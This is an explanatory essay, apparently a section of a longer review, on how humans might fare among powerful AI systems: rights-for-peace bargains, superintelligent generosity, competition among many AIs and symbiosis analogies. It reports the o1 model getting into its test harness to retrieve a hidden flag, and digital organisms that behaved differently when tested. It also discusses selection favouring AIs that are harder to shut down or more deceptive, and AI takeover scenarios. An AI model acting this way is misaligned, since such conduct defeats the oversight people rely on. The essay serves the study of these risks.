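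Salib and Goldstein accept that their bargain fails against an AI that could easily win a war and had no use for human work. They hope to postpone this by attaching duties to the rights. AI systems would have no right to copy themselves or keep their activities private, and the law could forbid them from improving themselves without human oversight or from spending money on weapons and political influence. People could also increase what an AI would lose in a war, for example with a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI seized power. In the formula, an AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would still concede up to 20% if people could guarantee the destruction of a fifth of what it wanted. But the AI would have good reason to find and disable the system first, and a false alarm could do enormous damage.

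The proposal would create a population of AIs that earn and keep their own money, which is what Beren Millidge wants to ban. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights at worst delays the conflict. They concede that the delay could make the eventual conflict much worse if the AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. Their reply also depends on the payoffs in the first table, which make an attack the best choice for any AI without rights. If some AI systems would have stayed peaceful without rights, granting them rights could create a danger where there was little before.

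An AI might keep its promises after it no longer had to. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggests that a superintelligence might treat its makers well so that any others it met later would trust it. Another replies that humans would seem to it like a type of rock, and breaking a promise to a rock doesn't hurt anyone's reputation. Building AI that valued keeping its word would be safer than relying on its concern for reputation. This would be a partial form of alignment, perhaps easier than getting AI to share human goals in general, but people would have to achieve it before they made the deal.

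Humans would gain more influence by bargaining with AIs than by being useful to them, because people with leverage can demand a say in decisions as well as food and medicine. They would be wise to demand that say early, in a form they could enforce themselves.

### A sliver of sunlight

Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the Sun's energy. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude from the size of the solar system that humanity is safe.

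Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and that Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He might pay that much for a biscuit, but only if he wanted it. An AI that wanted nothing for humans would have no reason to leave them any sunlight, however rich it was.

Yudkowsky also doubts that AI systems would be content with less than everything. He argues that if OpenAI built one that only wanted to live in the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent, and cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test had kept the server from starting, so the model found a way into the system that ran the test and launched a new copy of the server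 with a command to print the text.

Paul Christiano has a better argument for generosity, which gives a reason why an AI might share anything with people. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy and have many separate parts. At least one part might then give a little weight to what existing creatures want, even if only a trillionth of the total. Training would hardly discourage such a small concern, because acting on it would use almost none of the AI's resources.

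A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 19 times as much energy as humanity uses now. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so bare survival for eight billion people would take 800 billion watts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would take about 450 trillionths of that output, but only a trillionth of the energy available to an AI that had spread to 450 similar stars.

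The comparison with Arnault is less damaging to Christiano's argument. One reader points out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. As a share of his $170 billion, that is more than a million times the fraction of sunlight that Earth needs. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that Arnault chooses his own causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that an AI would have other claimants to consider, since all the earlier AI models might want an Earth too if humans got one. But humans are already here, and AI systems will have to do something with them, whereas most other possible beneficiaries don't exist yet. Humans therefore have a better claim on an AI than a stranger has on Arnault, but only if the AI cares about existing creatures at all.

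To spare Earth, an AI might also have to give up more than the sunlight that reaches it. *On Eating the Sun* observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which an extremely advanced computer would need. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to make light for Earth, because leaving a gap in its solar collectors would no longer work. The first factories would also be on Earth, so an AI in a hurry might value Earth's metals far more than their share of the solar system's supply would suggest. A very slight concern for people might not outweigh the delay of getting metals elsewhere.

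Nate Soares, an AI researcher who debated the question with Christiano, agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they wanted in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would. An AI might care about human smiles and manufacture billions of them, or keep people in a pleasant stupor. Christiano finds it plausible that AI would care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want, and objects mainly to the assumption that it would not care at all. His argument is therefore a reason to think total indifference is less likely, but it doesn't show that people would enjoy the future an AI gave them.

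If an AI cared about humans in the right way, it could make them more comfortable than any wage would by giving them even a tiny fraction of an AI economy. This would give them no influence, though, because the AI would decide how much to give and when to stop.

### Coexistence among rivals

A more general argument for optimism is that powerful agents with different goals seldom destroy one another. On this view, they usually settle into mutualism, in which both sides benefit, or into avoidance or indifference. People look after bees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish, and ignore most plankton. Companies and criminal gangs mostly find it cheaper to look for new markets than to wipe out competitors. Greater intelligence would make it easier for AI to kill people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so catastrophe need not become more likely.

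Counting relationships in this way is misleading, because most pairs of species never want the same thing. The relevant cases are those where the stronger side wanted the place where the weaker side lived. Gorillas lost much of their forest to people who bore them no ill will, so an AI's indifference to humans would be little reassurance. More capable agents can also use more kinds of material. Plankton are fairly safe from builders because people don't build cities out of seawater, but an AI that could turn almost any material into computers would give up more by leaving things alone.

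Mutualism can also mean domestication. A pet cat is fed and housed, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has kittens. Gangs and companies that avoid all-out war are in a stronger position than the cat. They hold back because each can hurt the other, and people would lose that leverage against a much stronger AI.

People might recover some leverage if there were many AI systems and none could defeat all the rest. In a draft paper on whether to expect one superintelligence or several, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several would be safer. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeated all the others, it would have a 10% chance of being aligned, but if a large number survived, about a tenth of them would be aligned and people would have some powerful advocates.

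This reasoning works best if the chances are independent. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If all 20 are copies of one model, the chance stays at 10%. A few aligned systems might be too weak to protect anyone, although they could still bargain on people's behalf.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could have some influence even if most AI systems did not share human goals, just as small states do in international alliances. Two evenly matched AI blocs might each want human support if people still controlled some land, factories or votes. This is the most promising way for a weak humanity to keep a real say in the future, because each bloc would have to consult a partner that could change sides. But the blocs could also agree to divide what humans had, which would become easier as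 AI systems got better at cooperating. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that people could become "civilian casualties" of a long war between AI systems, and that frequent wars might make a single dominant AI the safer option.

The balance between rivals also has to last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI to become powerful tries to disable the next before it can defend itself, and succeeds if:

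attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI is 15 days behind it and needs 3 days to build a defence. The second AI's defence is ready on day 18, so both survive. If the second AI is instead 60 days behind and the attack takes only 6 days to prepare, the first AI wins before the second is powerful enough to begin its defence. A closer race between AI developers would therefore make a single dominant AI less likely, but it would also leave each developer less time to check whether its system was aligned.

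## Whether human values would survive competition among many AIs

Even if humans no longer decided anything important, they could still have a large share of the future, measured by how well it reflected their values. AI systems would have to care about some of the things people care about, such as friendship, fairness and curiosity, though a world with those values and no people would fit human values only in part. The outcome would depend on the goals the dominant AI started with or, if many AI systems competed, on both their starting goals and which goals helped them win.

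### How competition can destroy what everybody wants

Scott Alexander made the classic pessimistic argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps people in situations they all hate.

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. The neighbours notice and do the same. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, the polluters earn $600, less than when everybody filtered, but those who still filter earn only $300.

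Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that niceness could triumph if people were only 95% selfish. The fish farm example suggests that this is too hopeful. A farmer who switches off his filter gains $299 and costs the other farmers a total of $999. If he values each dollar they lose at five cents, he counts the harm as about $50, so he still gains by polluting. He would keep the filter on only if he valued each dollar at about 30 cents or more.

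Alexander also imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. As they multiply, food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food raise more young, and eventually the artists die out. Alexander concludes from such cases that whenever competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value, those who do so replace those who don't. Everyone ends up equally competitive again, but without the thing they sacrificed.

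Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* lists Alexander's four reasons why human life has not yet become this bleak. There are spare resources, physical limits make some cruelties inefficient, firms and politicians have to please people to succeed, and people can coordinate. Alexander expects technology to weaken these protections. For example, AI systems that copied themselves could soon use up any spare resources, and if they traded mainly with one another, they would have little reason to please people. He hopes for a "Gardener", a single power that pursues human values and keeps competition in check. The outcome would then depend on the Gardener's own goals.

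Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) separates two problems that Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay treats as one. The first is a failure to coordinate, which the fish farmers could solve with an enforceable agreement because they would all prefer a clean lake. The second is that some agents might want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith calls them locusts, and imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would want to avoid this waste and might agree to stop it, but locusts would have no reason to agree. They are a counterexample to Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, because anyone who wants to use a galaxy for something can't copy a strategy of burning it.

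### Whether selection would favour selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI developers and users will probably produce selfish AI systems, even if nobody designs them to be selfish. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. Lions know nothing about genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among them.

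Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential success: some kinds spread faster than others.

AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies adapt models to different jobs, build new models with the designs and data of old ones, and copy what sells. Hendrycks imagines some firms telling their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous firms tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options and will generally do better, so other firms will copy them. Likewise, AIs that are harder to switch off will tend to last longer.

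Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend from AI systems to humans. Animals help those who can return the favour, and humans would eventually have little to offer. They also help relatives. A gene for helping relatives can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

(Hendrycks states this backwards, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.) Two copies of one AI model are as closely related as possible, while humans and AI systems are hardly related. Groups whose members help one another can also defeat other groups, but AI systems would gain nothing by including humans who contributed nothing. All three mechanisms could therefore lead AI systems to be kind to one another but not to humans.

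Hendrycks argues that the moral reasoning of more intelligent AI would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems choose to act on them. An AI that set out to maximise total pleasure, for instance, might reach a conclusion like Shiller's and replace humans with happier machines.

### Breeding AI and letting it run wild

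Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but not which traits will win. Sheepdogs meet these conditions, and farmers have bred them to be obedient. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that people who choose which AI systems to copy can likewise choose docile ones, so even ruthless market competition need not favour selfishness. On this view, the danger comes from blind selection, in which systems reproduce without human supervision.

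In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels replied that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select cows for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't make cows harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak answer, because an AI agent that can use bank accounts and write software has many more ways to escape control than a program that only chooses moves on a board.

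Müller and his colleagues also point out that developers are not the only people who select AI. Users may prefer AI that holds their attention, and criminals may prefer AI that attacks computers. Boudry says that this is still breeding, because humans choose the traits. He is right that humans do the choosing, but a deceptive AI can still spread because customers like it. El and Zou found some evidence of this pressure in a paper that Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* connects with Alexander's essay. When they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, the models became more deceptive as they became more persuasive.

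Existing AI systems are still some way from blind selection. Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI coding agents rewrite themselves to produce new versions. Human-made programming tests largely determine which agents get to do this, so people still direct the selection. In Tierra, by contrast, simple programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time inside a closed computer system. They have evolved parasitism, deception and arms races that nobody designed. Tierra shows that blind selection can happen in software, though its programs are far simpler than modern AI.

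Boudry thinks some AI will probably reproduce in the wild eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects this to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI hunting down the rest. But his reassurance mostly applies while humans still do the breeding. If they no longer decided anything, their earlier choices would determine only what AI was like at the start. One of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI might likewise stay friendly for some time after people lost control, but it is uncertain how long, since AI generations could be far shorter than dog generations.

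### Competition as the source of human values

Millidge gave a more hopeful account in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025. He accepts that many AI systems might compete harshly for resources, but argues that competition does not always destroy values, since humans evolved under harsh competition and still have them.

Millidge begins with plankton. There are a great many kinds, though we might expect one perfect kind to replace the rest, because they all compete fiercely for sunlight and nutrients in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere. The variety persists partly because organisms have limited energy, so one that uses more for growth has less for defence. New species also create opportunities for others, such as the parasites that live on them.

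A type can even do worse as it becomes more common. This is a case of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which how well a type does depends on how common it is. Suppose a fast-growing plankton would increase by 30% a week if not for a virus, which spreads more easily as the plankton becomes more common. The virus cuts the plankton's weekly growth by 40 percentage points times the plankton's share of the population. A slower plankton resists the virus and always grows by 10% a week.

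| Share of fast type | Growth of fast type | Growth of slow type | Fast type's share then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 10% | Rises |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | Stays the same |
| 90% | −6% | 10% | Falls |

Neither type can eliminate the other. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone about to take over. Carlsmith likewise notes that competitors don't form a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

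This is a good reply to the fear that all AI systems will become identical, but diversity doesn't protect any particular value. Suppose there were a third kind of plankton that resists the virus but spends some of its energy making art, so that it grows by only 5% a week. When the other two are in balance, its share halves about every 15 weeks. The ocean stays diverse, but the art disappears, as it did on Alexander's island. A value can survive this kind of competition only if it helps its holders or if they have resources to spare.

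Millidge thinks many human values do help in competition, because cooperation is a powerful strategy. Suppose there are two groups of 100, and cooperators increase by a percentage equal to their share of their group. Selfish members get the same benefits without contributing, so they grow 10 percentage points faster than the cooperators in their group.

| | Cooperators | Selfish members |
|---|---|---|
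| Mostly cooperative group | 80 → 144 | 20 → 38 |
| Mostly selfish group | 20 → 24 | 80 → 104 |
| Total | 100 → 168 | 100 → 142 |

Cooperators become a slightly smaller part of each group, but their share of the total rises from 50% to 54% because the more cooperative group grows much faster. If nothing else changed, selfish members would eventually take over both groups. Successful groups therefore need ways to punish cheating, and Millidge traces anger and envy to this need. He thinks affection helps animals find allies and curiosity helps them learn. Human societies later turned such drives into ideas like honour, charity and justice, which they teach to each generation. Language models learn these ideas from human writing, so AI systems would not have to evolve them from nothing.

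### When cooperation stops paying

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to evolve everywhere. He lists six conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Cheating and deception are possible, but agents can detect and punish them.
- Agents remember one another and have reputations. They can then cooperate at first, punish those who cheat, and forgive an occasional lapse.
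- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules.

AI systems might communicate far better than people do, perhaps by passing their internal states directly to one another. But they could fail to meet several of the other conditions. Large gaps in power would give the strongest less reason to cooperate. Millidge adds that an AI stronger than any single rival could still be weaker than all of them together, so coalitions could still matter until one AI was stronger than all the others combined.

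Perfect monitoring would help AI systems cooperate but might still destroy some values. If the systems could read one another's thoughts, none could cheat, and they would no longer need trust, honour or anger at cheats. Millidge suspects this might be a good thing. It would at least be better than losing those values because cheats outcompeted everyone who held them.

AI systems might also merge instead of trading. One reader suggested that an AI with 1% of the bargaining power could join a much stronger one if the result cared 1% about what it wanted. Ideas about fairness between separate people would not obviously apply to minds that could combine and divide. (Millidge speculates that merging could go on to produce giant "super-minds".)

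Very long lives could help or harm cooperation among AIs. An AI that expects to deal with its partners for thousands of years has more to lose by cheating them. But if one immortal AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples, they have much less to trade than two people with dozens of changing wants, and they may fight over the distant future.

Computing power raises a more basic problem. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat. An agent who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, but the partner never cooperates again. If p is the chance of another meeting after each one, cooperation pays when

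3 ÷ (1 − p) > 5 + p ÷ (1 − p), or p > 50%

Most people follow a rule against stealing from friends, even when they might get away with it, rather than working out p each time. An AI that could always estimate p accurately would not need the rule, so it might cooperate for centuries and then cheat when p fell to 49%.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

Several readers of the talk thought Millidge had explained how something other than human values would survive. One reader could imagine a society of machines with trust, reputations, coalitions and even play, but saw no good reason to expect it to include humans, or machines with any experiences. This reader pointed out that companies also have reputations and make agreements, yet a world with only companies would be dead. Another noted that humans developed goodness among people of similar power, and that their treatment of other species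 is not encouraging.

Others doubted how far AI values would resemble human ones. Evolution might have given intelligent social animals drives as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Even recognisable values might not be good. For example, a group could have a recognisable idea of justice but punish cheats harshly and ignore anyone too weak to join it.

One reader distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. People drop useful habits as soon as they stop working. The reader, for example, switched calendars after five years when somebody suggested a better kind. Agents that cooperate only because it benefits them will turn on their allies just as easily when it no longer does, even if cooperating has long been automatic. Evolution made humans want friendship for its own sake, but a capable AI could work out when to act like a friend without ever wanting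 one.

This objection is the most damaging to Millidge's argument, because his own account of computing power implies much the same. But it doesn't show that AI systems must lack real attachments. Training might produce them, as evolution did in humans, and an agent that others know to be sincere may attract more allies than one that is always calculating.

Millidge largely agreed with the reader who said that no natural force systematically produces goodness. He replied that competition can produce it, as it did in human evolution, but doesn't always. He still thinks cooperation may be a common outcome, though it need not involve humans or match the values people call good. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect a varied and orderly AI civilisation than one that shares human values.

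Some people would accept competition changing human values. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Earth A Status Report*, on Overcoming Bias, that evolution will go on changing his descendants, including their values where necessary, and that he is mainly grateful to be alive. But a value's success in competition isn't a reason to think it's right.

### Keeping most of the population aligned

Millidge says he has no good answers about what to do, but he offers two preliminary ones and also suggests that people connect their brains to AI. One of the two is to align as many AI systems as possible. If somebody then builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the others will have a strong reason to join forces and stop it. Hendrycks, who is much more pessimistic, also considers coalitions against cheats one of the more promising safeguards.

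Starting with a majority of aligned AI systems is not enough if the unaligned minority spreads faster. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are unaligned and that they multiply 5% faster than the rest in each generation. They become the majority after about 94 generations, which might not take long. A coalition could cancel this advantage by finding and shutting down about one in twenty unaligned systems per generation, but the systems it missed would tend to be the best at hiding. Müller and his colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria to multiply.

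Millidge's other proposal is to rely on overlapping values. Different people will align AI to different things, and he expects the values these systems share to be fairly good for humans. But the overlap could be small. Suppose each of 20 AI systems holds 90% of the values people care about, and each lacks a different, random tenth. All 20 would share only about 12% of those values (0.9²⁰), but almost every value would be held by most systems. So the proposal works much better if a majority of the systems can protect a value than if all of them have to agree.

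Having many AIs would do little to protect a human value that all of them lacked. Concern for the weak is likely to be missing, because helping those who can't return a favour or punish an injury brings little competitive advantage. Humans would be the weak in this world, so they would have to build that concern into AI while they still controlled its development. The AIs that had it would then have to protect it against rivals that lacked it.

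Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require real limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He warns that a power strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or stop all learning and growth. A coalition of mostly aligned AI systems might be safer than a single Gardener because its members could restrain one another, but it would have to act before the locusts grew too strong to stop.

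## What symbiosis suggests about a partnership between humans and AI

People might be safer among powerful AI systems if they were part of something those systems could not do without. Biologists call a close and lasting association between different kinds of organism a symbiosis. In mutualism both sides gain, as when corals shelter algae that make food for them from sunlight. In parasitism one side gains by harming the other, as a tapeworm does. A partnership can also become harmful. When the water gets too warm, the algae begin to poison the coral, which expels them and may then starve.

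The closest symbiosis produced the complex cell, from which every animal, plant and fungus descends. One of the original partners survives as the mitochondrion, which nearly all of these organisms need but which has almost no control over them. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks humans could end up in a similar position in a partnership with AI.

### What keeps partners honest

On coral reefs, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, although they prefer the skin's mucus. A larger fish that gets bitten for its mucus can go to a different cleaner next time, which biologists call partner choice. Soybean plants use sanctions instead. Bacteria in their roots turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and the plant supplies less oxygen to clusters of bacteria that stop doing so.

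Shared reproduction ties partners together more tightly. Suppose a microbe sends a fraction v of its offspring into its host's young and the rest into unrelated hosts. A greedier strain spreads to unrelated hosts 50% faster but costs its own host 10% of its young. Greed fails to pay when

10% × v > 50% × (1 − v), or v > 83%

A microbe that can spread only through its host's offspring gains nothing by harming the host, but one that spreads mostly to unrelated hosts can harm its current host and still spread.

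*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Hosts suffered most from losing bacteria that supplied nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that partners that reproduce together come to need each other.

An AI system's reproduction depends very little on that of the people who use it. A company runs millions of copies of a model if enough customers pay for it, so harm to any one customer hardly affects how far the model spreads. Partner choice works better because people can switch to a rival's model, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Developers can also sanction a system that misbehaves by retraining or withdrawing it.

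Sanctions depend on tests that the system can't fool. Rainey (2023), in an essay for general readers, describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with simple programs that copied themselves and mutated. To keep faster copiers from taking over, Ofria put each mutant in a separate test area, measured its speed and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved to stop copying themselves in the test area and resume once they were back among the others. Ofria then varied the test area at random, and the programs evolved a way around that too.

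### How a bacterium became part of the cell

The host in the partnership that produced the complex cell was an archaeon, one of a group of single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but have a separate ancestry. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) estimated the order of events from accidentally duplicated genes. The two copies of such a gene gather different mutations over time, so the differences between them show roughly when the gene was duplicated. From 135 gene families, the researchers concluded that the host already had an internal skeleton, membrane compartments and a nucleus when the bacterium began living inside it, about 2.2 billion years ago.

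*Eukaryogenesis*, a reply published in February 2026, says the dates may well be right but rest heavily on one kind of analysis. It argues that it is premature to reject older theories in which the bacterium's energy made the host's complexity possible. The disagreement affects the analogy with AI because it is about whether the host was already complex when it took in a useful bacterium or needed the bacterium to become complex.

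In Rainey's account, the partnership between the archaeon and the bacterium probably began as a loose association and went through a long period of conflict. Eventually the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. The two then replicated together, so natural selection could act on the pair as a unit.

The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes. Some genes were useless inside another cell. Others moved into the host's chromosomes, which sometimes picked up fragments of DNA when one of the bacteria died. Once the host could make a protein and deliver it to the surviving bacteria, they no longer needed their own copy of the gene. Between 1,000 and 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus, according to *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016).

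The host also supplied new proteins. Gabaldón and Huynen (2007), in *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle*, reconstructed the bacterium's proteins from the genes of living species and compared them with those of the mitochondrion, which the bacterium became. They could trace only 138 of 847 human mitochondrial proteins, about 16%, to the bacterium. Host proteins had replaced nearly all of those that once controlled the bacterium's division and its responses to signals. Another protein added later carries energy-rich molecules out of the mitochondrion for the rest of the cell to use. They conclude that the host "hijacked" the bacterium.

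### What the mitochondrion kept

The bacterium that became mitochondria did extremely well in terms of numbers. *MitoCOGs* reports that all mitochondria descend from a single ancestral partnership, and *HSP47 in Mitochondria* notes that one human cell can contain thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA. The bacterium also did well in terms of how much its hosts need it, because most complex cells would die without mitochondria.

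The mitochondrion kept very little control. In mammals, its DNA carries instructions for only 13 proteins, all core parts of the machinery that releases energy from food. Genes in the nucleus supply more than 1,000 others, according to *MitoCarta2.0*. *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* describes a later version of that inventory with 1,136 mitochondrial proteins, so the mitochondrion carries the instructions for about 1% of its own proteins. Mitochondria also help to trigger the death of damaged cells, but the instructions for this come from the nucleus, since none of the 13 proteins has that job, so it doesn't give mitochondria a veto over the cell.

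In human terms, the mitochondrion has a large share of the resources and almost no share in the decisions. Its ancestor's genes have somewhat wider influence. About two-thirds of the bacterial proteins that Gabaldón and Huynen identified in human cells now work outside the mitochondrion. Human ideas might similarly survive in many AI systems even if humans themselves had little say.

Partners that were once necessary have not always stayed necessary, either. *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria. In places with little oxygen, its ancestors had stopped relying on mitochondria for energy, but they still needed a way to assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that every cell requires. They then acquired bacterial genes that did this job elsewhere in the cell. Karnkowska and Hampl stress that such a loss is rare, because a cell must replace everything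 the mitochondrion does. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* has since confirmed the loss in three related species and dates it to about 100 million years ago. By then, their ancestors had had mitochondria for roughly two billion years.

### An assistant that children inherit

The origin of the complex cell was a transition in individuality, an evolutionary change in which units that reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call such a transition fraternal if it unites relatives, such as the cells of a body, and egalitarian if it unites unrelated partners. Despite the name, the partners in an egalitarian transition need not end up equal.

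In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that humans and AI could begin an egalitarian transition soon. Natural selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, and new partnerships usually do none of this reliably. Rainey argues that outside conditions can supply these properties at first, like scaffolding.

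Colleagues of Rainey's demonstrated this with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both strains survived. The experimenters' rule made each strain's survival depend on the mixture, even though the bacteria had no arrangement to cooperate.

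For humans, the rule might be a law that everyone must carry an AI device and that parents must copy its contents onto their children's devices. The copied algorithms would have learned from the parents, so each child would inherit a partnership as well as genes. If some partnerships helped people have more surviving children, those partnerships would spread. People would then come to depend on their devices, as the devices already depend on people, and the law might eventually become unnecessary. Rainey points out that parents already pass on old phones with their apps and subscriptions.

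Rainey argues that people and AI can adapt to each other far faster than people and earlier tools could, because AI can learn from its user and respond at once. This is his reply to the objection that people have long depended on tools such as hammers and passed them on, yet nobody expects people to merge with them. He also worries that a government or a religious group could serve its own goals by altering what children inherit.

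But natural selection among families would be very slow. If 1% of families had a kind of assistant that led them to have 10% more children per generation than other families, they would become the majority after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. AI changes noticeably within months. The assistants might shape their users quickly, but companies and laws would influence that far more than differences in family size would.

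### Three routes to a joint individual

In September 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, published an opinion article in *PNAS* about a less personal kind of AI. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening, which describes a hypothetical worldwide system "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The system would advise people, mediate between them, learn from humanity and gradually shape it.

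The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises the signs that Rainey and Hochberg already see. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they receive, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. They describe a future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information hub. Hochberg says such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. This offers little reassurance to humans, who would be the parts in this case. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg's article sets two goals, preserving human agency and cooperative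 integration.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks more carefully when such a system would count as a new individual. "Autogenic" means that one partner arises from within the other's lineage, as AI arises from human work, instead of joining from outside. This can turn out badly for the lineage that produced it, as with the cancers that spread between Tasmanian devils. Rainey considers three routes:

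- **Persistent AI.** AI systems last for a long time, and their makers update them without the systems reproducing. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description. They can change which people do well, but a human and an AI system have no joint offspring, so the pair is not a new evolutionary individual.
- **Replicating AI.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages, then form lasting partnerships with humans. If the partners' reproduction becomes reliably linked, selection can act on the pair and a new individual can emerge. Until then, their interests may diverge, so the partnership needs sanctions, partner choice or some form of policing.
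- **Inherited AI.** Parents pass AI systems to their children, as in the 2023 proposal. The pair has parents and offspring from the beginning, which makes this the clearest route to a new individual.

Whether symbiotic partners become a new individual depends on whether they reproduce jointly, which has little to do with who is in charge. A persistent AI could run every government on Earth while humans went on having children as before. Humanity would then have lost control, though biologists would not consider humans and the AI a new individual.

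### Firms that have offspring

Rainey's most realistic example is a company. Firms vary and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. Suppose a delivery firm stores its routines, records, training courses and hiring rules in an AI system. An investor copies the system to another city, where it recruits 200 people and runs the business in the same way. The new firm resembles its parent because both follow the same AI, and it can reproduce in the same way. Competition would then favour the AI systems that multiplied fastest.

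The employees would not need to inherit anything. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines and decisions. He credits Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna with the idea that businesses might be suited to this. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt examines how humans and replicating AI could come under this kind of selection at all.

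Restaurant chains already do something similar with a manual and a brand, but they need managers to interpret the manual, and those managers may improve on it or ignore it. An AI system could interpret the manual itself, and an owner could copy the system in an afternoon. This makes firms a much faster route than families. This route also resembles gradual disempowerment, with the added possibility that firms that kept humans in charge would leave fewer copies of themselves.

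Rainey argues that having created AI would not protect humans once selection acted on the two together. In every known transition of this kind, Rainey writes, the parts have progressively lost autonomy, and the partner best placed to coordinate reproduction and information may take control. Humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

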